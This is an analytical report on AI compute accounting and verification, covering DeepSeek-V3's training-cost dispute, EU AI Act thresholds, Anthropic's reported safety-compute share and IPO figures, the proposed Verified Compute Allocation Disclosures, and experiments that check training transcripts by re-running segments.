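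Other critics pointed to how much hardware DeepSeek has. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, believes DeepSeek has access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and has ordered more chips of a weaker type, the H20. It estimates server spending at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, a trading firm, and the two use them for trading and serving customers as well as for training and research.

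News coverage presented this as a refutation. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* compared a fleet of 50,000 Nvidia "Hopper" chips (the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20) with the 2,048 that DeepSeek said it had used. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* reported SemiAnalysis's estimate of $1.3 billion in server spending, but correctly noted that 50,000 Hoppers are not the same as 50,000 H100s.

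The evidence for the larger number is thin. NSDPI's *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from a policy institute at the University of Virginia, calls the reports of 50,000 chips unsubstantiated and says that High-Flyer bought an unknown number of H800s before US rules blocked sales in October 2023. Zhao and colleagues state that DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000 chips on a network designed for up to 16,384, which they blame on "policy and regulatory constraints". Their figure covers only the cluster that trained V3, and DeepSeek could have had others.

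Even if the estimates of the fleet are right, they don't contradict the claim, because a company can own far more hardware than one model needs. Twenty thousand chips supply 175 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's declared training would have used 1.6 percent of them.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, drew a similar distinction between the cost of one model and DeepSeek's total spending. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* accepted that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of leading US models, at least in some respects, and at lower cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* quotes him as saying that the saving was "not anywhere near the ratios people have suggested", because training costs across the industry were already falling about fourfold each year. He thought DeepSeek's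 total spending was not vastly different from that of US laboratories. That view, though not the distinction itself, relied on the same unconfirmed report of 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei was also a competitor arguing for tighter export controls.

The $1 billion figure helps explain the size of the disagreement. It implies about $20,000 per chip, so buying the 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would have cost about $41 million, seven times DeepSeek's figure for renting them during the run.

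The most specific criticism concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). DeepSeek distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from a model in its R1 series. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call the $6 million figure misleadingly low because it omits the cost of training the teacher, a cost DeepSeek had not published when they wrote. They conclude that the true cost was much greater.

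The omission is real, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI explains that the released R1 was built on V3's pre-training run. If the teacher model also started from V3's base model, most of its training is already counted in the 2.664 million GPU hours, and only the later reinforcement learning is missing. If the teacher started from an older model, that model's training is missing too.

### Where the count stops

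DeepSeek openly stated what its total covers, so it would be unfair to call the total false for leaving out research. But the published rules differ on whether the total is suitable for a regulator's purposes.

In its July *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. Casper and colleagues propose a wider rule that counts all compute the developer used to build the model.

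| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | DeepSeek's total for V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Included | Included, except work done only to reduce risks to society | Included |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Excluded | Included | Excluded |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, with discarded samples | Included | Not itemised |
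| Training a teacher for distillation | Excluded | Included | Excluded |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Excluded | Included | Included in the hours |

The Commission accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's design. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgement, and the developer has to document its assumptions. Operations count equally whatever their precision, so DeepSeek's 8-bit operations count in full.

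For V3, both methods give a total well below 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. At the measured speed of 385 trillion FLOP per second, the full 2.788 million GPU-hours come to 3.9 × 10^24. An outsider who did not know the speed and assumed 50 percent utilisation, as the Commission does in its worked examples, would get 5.0 × 10^24. That is 28 percent higher than the better estimate but within the Commission's margin.

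Careless use of the design-based method would put V3 over the threshold. The Commission's short formula multiplies six by the *total* number of parameters, and the guidelines restrict it to some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. With V3's 671 billion parameters, it gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. That is impossible given the declared hours, because each chip would have had to run at more than three times its 8-bit peak. An auditor who has both the design data and the chip hours can catch this mistake before it reaches a report.

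According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold. The developer can then contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and V3 is far above it.

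If an auditor has confirmed V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours but has no records of DeepSeek's earlier research, the gap doesn't matter under the Commission's rule, which excludes that research. Under the rule that Casper and colleagues propose, the auditor couldn't determine whether V3 crossed the threshold. Research using 1.6 times as much compute as the final run would take V3 past 10^25 FLOP. At the final run's speed, that research would take 4.4 million GPU-hours, or 2.5 percent of what the 20,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's figure could supply in a year.

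Synthetic data could raise the total. The Commission would count the computation used to generate private training examples for V3, and DeepSeek's table does not show whether its total includes this. But generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is a third of the computation needed to train on it. With a model of V3's size, DeepSeek would have had to generate about 80 trillion tokens, more than five times V3's whole training set, to push the total past the 10^25 threshold. An auditor could therefore confirm that V3 was below the threshold without resolving this gap.

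The evidence for the declared hours is much weaker. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken about 7.2 million GPU-hours at the measured speed. V3's cluster would have needed 147 days, but the 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could have done it in a month if DeepSeek had been able to connect them. Nothing in the published record suggests this happened, but an auditor would need records from the other chips to rule it out, because calculations based on V3's parameters can't.

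Developers could also game both sets of rules. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, so a developer could lower its total by publishing the data it generated. It could also put most of its compute into a teacher model and count only the student's. When a developer instead builds a new model on an old one's parameters, the old model's training does count. Under the Commission's rule, R1's total therefore includes V3's compute, while V3's total includes none of the compute that trained its teacher.

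Casper and colleagues designed their principles to close such loopholes. They would exempt free, openly available resources from other developers, but suggest counting anything the same developer released in roughly the six months before the project began. They criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for excluding discarded branches and repeated calculations. The Commission later took much the same position as the forum on both points.

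The wider count has its own problems. Research rarely contributes to only one model, and Casper and colleagues concede that some ambiguity is inevitable. If an experiment in 2023 improved three later models, an auditor would need a rule for dividing it among them, and their paper does not provide one. They also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, which gives developers a reason to label ordinary training as safety work. To address these problems, they would require an itemised, auditable report that justifies each estimate and exemption. They would also allow reasonable estimates where exact data is unavailable, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly.

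DeepSeek's table has three lines. If it had also listed the teacher, the synthetic data and the main experiments separately, readers could have chosen which of them to count, and that would have settled much of the argument over V3.

### How many public claims outsiders can check

DeepSeek disclosed more than most developers do. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury tested how far outsiders could validate AI developers' public claims using only the information released with them. Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and scored each on a custom six-field rubric to assess whether someone else could reproduce it. Only 21 percent, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable.

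Most of the failures came from three problems: ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer had run the test, and outsiders' lack of access to the setting in which the evaluation took place. Developers could fix the first two by writing more carefully, and Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard aimed at these failures. Giving outsiders access is harder, because it may require a developer to share private test questions or an unreleased version of a model.

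A larger study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, found a similar problem with a different measure. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (the summaries developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1 percent were well supported and 20.1 percent had no support. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3 percent well supported. The two studies' headline percentages are not directly comparable, because a claim can have good supporting evidence that an outsider cannot reproduce.

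Chaudhury presents the 61-claim study as a proof of concept, and the 21 percent figure needs some caution. Even if the claims were a random sample, 61 is few enough that the share in a wider population could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 33 percent. A different rubric might also classify some claims differently. The rubric measures whether an outsider could check a claim, so the other 79 percent may include many true statements. The disclosures in the study concern performance, safety and reliability, so the result can't serve as an estimate for compute figures like DeepSeek's.

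## Anthropic's compute allocation and the proposal to verify such figures

Outsiders could compare the compute total DeepSeek published for one model with the model's size. They have no similar check for a compute allocation, which is how a developer divides its compute among purposes. A chip does much the same arithmetic for safety research as for a product upgrade, so only the developer's records show which it was used for. In September 2026, Anthropic published part of its allocation for a single week. In October, it filed to sell shares to the public, and the filing gives a much coarser breakdown, in dollars.

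### One week in July

The September figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. Soni reports in Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the sample week went to safety work. The share was 12 percent for research carried out by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the same figures and dates the week from 13 to 20 July.

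EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead interprets the 12 percent as the share of all R&D compute used by AI-driven research. Reuters and Mint agree with each other, so their reading is more likely. Their reading also implies a limit that an auditor could check. If 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research went to safety, that research can't have used more than about half of all R&D compute. Otherwise, its safety work alone would have exceeded the 6 percent of R&D compute estimated for all safety work.

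Soni reports that Anthropic described its figures as conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. How conservative this rule is depends on how much compute served both purposes. Suppose 6 percent of R&D compute went to pure safety work, 10 percent to mixed work and 84 percent to pure capability work. The safety share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule, 11 percent if the mixed work were split in half, and 16 percent if all of it were counted as safety.

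The rule settles ties, but someone still has to judge which projects are ties. If staff consider a project 60 percent safety and 40 percent capability, all of its compute would presumably count as safety. An auditor would therefore want to examine the projects near the boundary, and find out who labelled them, before accepting that the figure errs on the low side.

One week of records can support a claim about that week but is weak evidence about the year, because the safety share can change a lot even when the safety work doesn't. If safety research uses 6 units of compute every week, its share is 6 percent when all R&D uses 100 units, but 10 percent when a big training run ends and R&D drops to 60 units. An auditor who draws several weeks at random after the quarter has ended can estimate a quarterly average, whereas a company that picks one week after seeing the numbers can choose a flattering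 one. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, and 6 percent would be an unlikely figure to choose for publicity.

Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, who will have access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams and will monitor metrics like these. Until they report, it is safest to say that Anthropic estimates it gave about 6 percent of its R&D compute to safety in one week of July 2026. The statement "Anthropic uses 6 percent of its compute for safety" is wrong because it omits the week and refers to all compute rather than R&D compute.

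### What the share filing adds

Before selling shares to the US public, a company must file a registration statement, usually on a form called the S-1. Anthropic's became public on 26 October and listed compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the cost of revenue, essentially the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion.

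Serving paying customers therefore took at most 27 percent of the compute bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to another $640 million, which would bring the maximum for all users to 34 percent. The remainder, at least $5.93 billion or 66 percent, covered training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. It describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) adds that the company assigns capacity where it is most productive. In a shared pool, the same chip could serve customers by day and run experiments at night. The cost of each activity then depends on how the company divides the chip's cost between them, including the cost of idle time, so two companies with identical usage could report different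 serving costs.

The dollar figures also can't be converted into GPU-hours. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD without disclosing any supplier's share, and it pays very different prices for capacity. In an amended filing, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of capacity secured on short-term commitments, at a much higher cost than its multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter. If the short-term capacity was twice as expensive per hour, it made up about half of that spending but only about a third of the hours.

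The two disclosures can't be combined into a reliable estimate of Anthropic's safety-compute budget for the first half of the year. Six percent of $5.93 billion is $356 million, but the 6 percent comes from a sample week in July, after the half-year had ended and at the start of a quarter in which Anthropic spent 2.2 times as much on compute as in an average quarter of the first half. The $5.93 billion also includes internal use of Claude that may have nothing to do with AI research.

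### Which figures an accountant has checked

US securities rules require audited annual accounts in a registration statement but let a company add unaudited accounts for part of a year. All of the spending figures above cover part of a year, so readers should treat them as unaudited unless an auditor's report in the filing names those periods.

| Figure | Who produced it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of R&D compute, 6% | Anthropic | Company estimate for one week, outside the accounts |
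| Compute, first half of 2026, $8.945 billion | Anthropic | Interim; treat as unaudited |
| Cost of revenue, first half of 2026, $2.38 billion | Anthropic | Interim; treat as unaudited |
| Compute, third quarter of 2026, $9.9 billion | Anthropic | Interim; treat as unaudited |
| Free access, up to $640 million | Tom's Hardware | Journalist's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware | Journalist's estimate, by subtraction |

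The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which receives these filings, does not vouch for them either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, includes the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Anthropic also says there that the information is incomplete and may change.

The interim figures agree with one another. CNN Chile gives compute spending of $18.808 billion for the first nine months, and subtracting the first-half figure leaves $9.863 billion, which matches the reported third quarter. This shows that journalists copied the numbers correctly and that Anthropic's two filings are consistent, but it doesn't verify the underlying invoices.

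A full audit of Anthropic's annual accounts would probably examine the split between cost of revenue and R&D, because each is a line in the income statement and investors care about the margin between revenue and serving costs. The auditor would have little reason to examine how R&D compute is split between safety and capabilities, since no line in the accounts depends on it. Anyone who wants that figure checked has to commission a separate review.

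### How Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures would work

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a design for that work in November 2026. It calls the result Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). The group wants AI companies to slow down, which it calls pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every pacing plan short of switching the chips off depends on knowing how the chips are used. Without that knowledge, a company could follow the agreed limits on the compute that outsiders watch and ignore them on the rest.

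Under the procedure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the company first logs every job in one database, recording its GPU-hours, chip type and time window. The other details it records depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Main additional entries |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents that it started or that started it |
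| Serving customers | Customer account, model, tokens, transcript, and whether the material later feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Account, model, tokens, transcript, whether it feeds into training, and links to research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, transcript, and links to the jobs it watches |

The company keeps no transcripts for customers with zero data retention, so the auditor has an account and a token count for that traffic but no text. The links between jobs matter because people no longer start all of them. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. If one of them launches a training experiment, the log has to connect the experiment to the agent, and the agent to the person or project it was working for.

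The company then converts all its chips to a common unit, such as the hours an H100 would need for the same work. The conversion ratio can change the share of compute attributed to each use. Suppose a company uses 50 million H100-hours for research and 50 million hours on another chip for customers. Research took 50 percent of the compute if the other chip counts as equal to an H100, but 56 percent if it counts as 0.8 of an H100. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their conversion ratios.

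Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes anything that improves what the company's models can do, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's reported rule for July, under which only an equal split had to count as capability. The project that was 60 percent safety would move from safety to capabilities. A company that switched from Anthropic's rule to this one could see its safety share fall without changing its research.

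The company also estimates how much capacity sat idle, such as spare machines and new racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's example, serving customers takes 19 percent of compute, monitoring for misuse 4, capabilities R&D 64, other R&D 4, and idle capacity 7. A further 2 percent serves customers but also feeds back into training, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent. Other R&D is 6 percent of all R&D compute in this example, the same share Anthropic reported for safety.

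The company would publish a breakdown like this perhaps every two weeks, explaining how it made the estimate and how the auditor checked it. It would also have to publish an estimated error rate, an analysis of possible mistakes, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. That last requirement goes further than financial auditing, where ISA 705 requires auditors to explain missing evidence only if they modify their opinion. Under VCAD, readers would see the unresolved discrepancies every time and could work out which claims they affect.

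Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, for instance, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction *f* of the compute outside that category belongs to mislabelled projects, 30 independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^30. That is about 4 percent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, 21 percent if a twentieth is, and 55 percent if a fiftieth is. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against large-scale mislabelling but weak evidence against small amounts. The sample is also useful only if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

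Finally, an independent auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland divides this task into confirming that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed allocation (accuracy) and confirming that there is no other compute (completeness).

Dean and Larsen also want companies to face consequences for false disclosures. They suggest that companies first include the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later move them to documents that carry more legal liability, such as financial filings. They expect executives who might be liable for an error to order more internal checks. Current filings are far from this. Anthropic's S-1 reports the compute bill to the nearest million dollars but doesn't disclose what share of the chips' time went to training.

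### The admitted weakness and the 6 percent error

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure is "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown". A company that publishes its allocation voluntarily, with no limit to meet, has only modest reasons to distort the figures. Once a limit applies, the company benefits from every hour of research it can move out of the capabilities category.

Dean and Larsen worry most about compute that falls outside the company's own logs and capabilities work that is put in the wrong category. Neither requires anyone to lie outright. Staff under pressure to meet a target may describe their projects in the most convenient way, and some may mislead their own executives. Dean and Larsen would have each disclosure state that the company is neither leaving compute out of its logs nor miscategorizing capabilities work. Auditors would class this statement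 as a written representation, so it would not help them find missing hours.

With additional measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies were trying hard to evade the check. This figure applies only to the strengthened version of the proposal, not to disclosures made under the basic one. It is also a projection for a system that has only been proposed, and nobody has derived it by running audits and comparing the results with the truth. In the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean say they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

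The effect of a 6 percent error also depends on whether it is a percentage of the measured value or of total compute. Larsen and Dean discuss capping capabilities work at 15 percent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a burst of progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. Suppose an auditor measures a company's capabilities share at 12 percent. If the error is 6 percent of the measured value, the true share is below 13 percent and the company is within the cap. If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, the true share could be as high as 18 percent and the auditor can't confirm compliance.

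With an error of 6 percentage points, an auditor could still confirm that a company had cut capabilities work from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent. But non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example gets 4 percent of compute, which is less than the error. If a company doubled its safety research or abandoned it, the auditor might not be able to distinguish the new disclosure from the last one.

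### Cost, confidentiality and the definition of capabilities

Keeping the logs should be cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add at most about 0.01 percent to the cost of running a model. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving customers in half a year, so storage for that period would cost at most about $240,000. Staff time is likely to cost more, because reviewers have to classify research projects and engineers have to answer the auditor's questions, and a two-week cycle means doing this 26 times a year. Sampling or a longer reporting period would reduce the work, but a longer period would also give a company more time before anyone notices a problem. There is no trial from which to estimate the total cost.

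Confidentiality is a more serious objection. A rival that saw capabilities research jump from 50 to 70 percent of a company's compute in two weeks could guess that a large training run had begun. Lifland partly answers this by treating the auditor's verification as essential and publication as only desirable. A regulator could receive the detailed figures while the public gets quarterly averages, or only a statement that the company stayed within a limit. But outsiders would then have to trust the auditor's judgement about discrepancies they could not see.

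OpenAI faced a similar choice about its internal record of how well successive models predict text, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern. At least one leading developer has therefore accepted some loss of secrecy for safety reasons. However, OpenAI chose what to reveal, and a compute log reveals much more about a company's plans than a single curve of model performance does.

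The definition of capabilities work may cause the most trouble in practice. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define it crisply and that there are many edge cases. They argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter much, provided that a company can't use compute from outside the category to make its models much more capable. This is reasonable for pacing, which aims to keep large amounts of capabilities research from escaping the limit. It works less well for a published figure on the share of compute spent on safety. If one company counts research on making models follow instructions as safety and another counts it as capabilities, their percentages aren't comparable, even if both report honestly. An auditor could report disputed projects separately, for example as "6 percent safety, 10 percent disputed", so that readers can apply either definition.

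Some critics would rather measure something other than compute. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking in a personal capacity. Tenobrus points out that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, so a company could hold its research compute constant and still speed up. VCAD partly addresses this, because experiments to improve algorithms count as capabilities work and a cap would restrict them too. Lifland considers slowing such software progress much more effective than only delaying training runs. But the disclosure would still not measure how much progress a company got from the compute it used.

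### What 8 million unexplained hours do to three claims

An auditor can use an incomplete allocation. In a hypothetical case, a company's chips supplied 100 million H100-hours in a 90-day quarter. The auditor confirms that 55 million went to capabilities research and 37 million to other uses, leaving 8 million unexplained.

Capabilities research's share was between 55 percent, if it received none of the unexplained hours, and 63 percent, if it received all of them. The auditor has no basis for choosing a figure within that range, including the midpoint, but the range is enough to settle some claims.

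| Claim | What the records allow | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research used at least 55 percent | 55 to 63 percent | Clean |
| Capabilities research used at most 60 percent | 55 to 63 percent | Disclaimer |
| No undeclared training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP | Up to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the unexplained hours | Disclaimer |

The last row requires a conversion from hours to operations. At 40 percent utilisation:

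8 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the unexplained hours could have included an undeclared run of that size. At 20 percent utilisation they would have supplied only 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but the auditor can't assume utilisation was that low for a job that nobody has identified.

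An adverse conclusion on the 60 percent claim would require evidence that more than 5 million of the unexplained hours went to capabilities research, and the auditor has none. The auditor could write:

*In our opinion, capabilities research used at least 55 percent of the company's declared compute in the quarter. We do not express a conclusion on whether it used more than 60 percent, or on whether an undeclared training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because we could not establish the purpose of 8 million H100-hours.*

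The auditor can do better without explaining every missing hour. Showing that 3 million of the 8 million went to something other than capabilities research would confirm "at most 60 percent", because the maximum share would then be 60. Confirming the training-run claim requires accounting for more hours. If power readings from individual machines showed that 6 million of the hours were idle, the other 2 million could supply about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP even at 8-bit precision and 60 percent utilisation, which is too little for a complete run above the threshold. The timing of the hours also helps. Eight million hours is equivalent to 3,700 chips running all quarter, and a block of neighbouring chips that ran without a break for weeks would look much more like a training run than short gaps scattered across the fleet.

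As with any compute accounting, these conclusions assume accurate job labels and a complete chip inventory. If the company had used another 10 million H100-hours at an undeclared site, the total would be 110 million. The capabilities share could then be as low as 50 percent, below the stated minimum of 55 percent, if the undeclared site did no capabilities research. It could be as high as 66 percent if all the undeclared and unexplained hours went to that research.

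An auditor can't assume that a developer's compute inventory is complete, because the developer could have rented undeclared capacity from many places outside the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

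## Experiments with partial training records and limited model access

To check which data a model learned from, or whether the released model came from the declared run, an auditor can repeat small parts of the training and compare the results with the developer's records. Counting GPU-hours can't show either. Researchers have tested this method on small models since 2021. Others have measured how well an auditor does with limited access to the model, which matters when records are missing and the model is the main evidence left.

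### Repeating parts of a training run

The records that an auditor needs for this are together called a training transcript. It contains the data in the order the model saw it, the training code and settings, the random seeds (the numbers from which a computer generates its random choices) and the checkpoints saved along the way. The training between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment. To check a segment, the auditor:

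1. loads the checkpoint at its start;
2. trains that model on the listed data, with the listed code, settings and seeds;
3. measures how far the resulting parameters are from the developer's next checkpoint;
4. accepts the segment if the distance is below a limit fixed in advance.

The auditor has to allow some distance because hardware and low-level software introduce small random differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured how quickly these build up. They trained image classifiers for 200 passes through a set of 50,000 pictures. When they repeated single steps of the smaller classifier's training, the results differed from the originals by about 0.1 percent of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated all 78,000 steps with the same starting parameters and data order, the difference was 96 percent of that distance. An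 auditor who repeated a whole run could therefore end up with a model that looks unrelated to the original, even if the developer was honest.

Software settings that reduce randomness cut the error to 57 percent, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Frequent checkpoints worked better. Saving one after each pass through the data, as many developers already do, kept the error well below the error from repeating the whole run.

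Jia and colleagues designed the method for ownership disputes, since someone who steals a model doesn't have its transcript. To save computation, their verifier re-runs only the segments with the largest parameter changes, where the researchers expect a forger's errors to be easiest to see. The verifier also tests whether the starting parameters look random. The smaller classifier failed this test after about seven training steps, when its accuracy was 10.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. If a developer starts from an older model, the verifier asks for that model's transcript too. Without it, an auditor can confirm only the later training.

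A training run's starting point also matters for compute thresholds. Shavit (2023) warns in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Researchers later found weaknesses in the original method, including ways to get forged transcripts past its checks.

### Checking the training data

Jia and colleagues wanted to stop forgers who use less computation than the original training required. A dishonest developer is harder to catch, because it has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computation than that to produce a false one. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to detect this kind of forgery. In their main experiments, they trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of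 web text in 18 segments.

In one method, the developer calculates the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset, and the seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document produces a completely different order. This makes it very hard to invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints. But the developer has to use this seed from the start, so an auditor can't add the protection to a run that has already finished.

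The other new check relies on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it has never seen. This effect fades gradually. A verifier can test each checkpoint on a small sample of the data it was supposedly just trained on, without repeating any training. With 1 percent of the data, the new checks use 1.3 percent as much compute as the original run.

Choi and colleagues tested four kinds of false transcript:

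| What the developer does | How the verifier can notice |
|---|---|
| Joins the records of two different runs | The parameters jump, and traces of earlier data suddenly disappear |
| Invents checkpoints by blending two real ones | The invented checkpoints show no sign of having just learned the listed data |
| Lists data that it left out of training | Too little of the listed data shows the expected effect |
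| Trains on extra data that it doesn't list | The parameters change unusually much, and re-running the segment gives a different result |

The memorisation test can't detect extra data, because the verifier can't test text it doesn't know about. Re-running revealed the additions in the experiment, which were either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent of code from GitHub in a single segment. Smaller additions could go unnoticed. Choi and colleagues say the method can't yet detect copyright violations, for example, so an auditor couldn't rely on it to confirm that a developer had used no customer conversations.

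The seed also requires the developer to know the data before training on it, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. That would have excluded little of DeepSeek-V3's training, since post-training took only about 0.2 percent of its GPU-hours. It would exclude a larger share of training for models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

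Frontier runs are also much larger than these experiments. By the short formula, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/500,000 of the compute for V3's pre-training. The memorisation effect became clearer in larger models, up to the one billion parameters Choi and colleagues tested, but it seemed weaker near the end of training. It is reasonable to expect the effect in frontier models too, but an auditor would need to measure it in those models before choosing a pass mark.

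### How many segments to check

Re-running is the stronger test, but an auditor can afford it for only some segments. Suppose a share *f* of them is false, meaning that a re-run would expose a mismatch. The reasoning is the same as for the random sample of projects in a compute disclosure. With *k* independent checks:

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

In a hypothetical ten-week run divided into 1,000 segments of about 100 minutes each, if 50 segments are false, 45 random checks have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. The checks use 4.5 percent of the run's compute. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, that is about 120,000 GPU-hours, or $240,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour.

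The auditor would need only 22 checks for the same chance if a tenth of the segments were false, but 230 if one in a hundred were. If only one segment in the run were false, the auditor would have to check 900 different segments.

The formula also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the chance that 45 checks catch a run with 5 percent false segments falls from 90 percent to 68 percent. The auditor should pick the segments only after the developer has handed over the full transcript, or at least a hash of it. Otherwise, the developer could correct only the segments that the auditor is about to check.

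Storage may be an obstacle too. A checkpoint of V3's parameters takes about 1.3 terabytes at 16-bit precision, so 1,000 of them would need 1.3 petabytes, even without the extra training state a faithful re-run needs. A developer therefore has an innocent reason to delete most checkpoints. But keeping only every tenth one makes each segment ten times longer, so each check takes ten times as much compute and random differences have more time to build up.

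### When some segments are missing

If 100 of the 1,000 segments are missing, the auditor can draw the 45 checks only from the other 900. The chance of catching the developer then depends on how many of the 50 false segments are missing.

| Missing segments | False share of what remains | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% |
| 100, including 5 false ones | 5% | 90% |
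| 100, including 25 false ones | 2.8% | 72% |
| 100, including all 50 false ones | 0% | 0% |

The second row is what a random disk failure would produce on average, and it doesn't weaken the test. In the last row, no number of checks would help. The auditor doesn't know which row applies, so it matters whether the developer could have chosen which records were lost.

If all 45 checks pass, the auditor can be 90 percent confident that fewer than 45 of the 900 available segments are false, assuming that re-running exposes every false one. In the worst case, the 100 missing segments are also false, for a total of at most 144. The auditor could still support the claim that at least 85 percent of the run followed the transcript. The claim that the run used no undeclared data would need a disclaimer, even if the auditor re-ran all 900 available segments.

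If the missing segments cover one continuous week, the auditor could try to repeat that week from the last surviving checkpoint before the gap, if the data list and code still exist. This would take a tenth of the compute used in the original run. Even if the developer was honest, the result might not match the next checkpoint because of the accumulated differences that Jia and colleagues measured.

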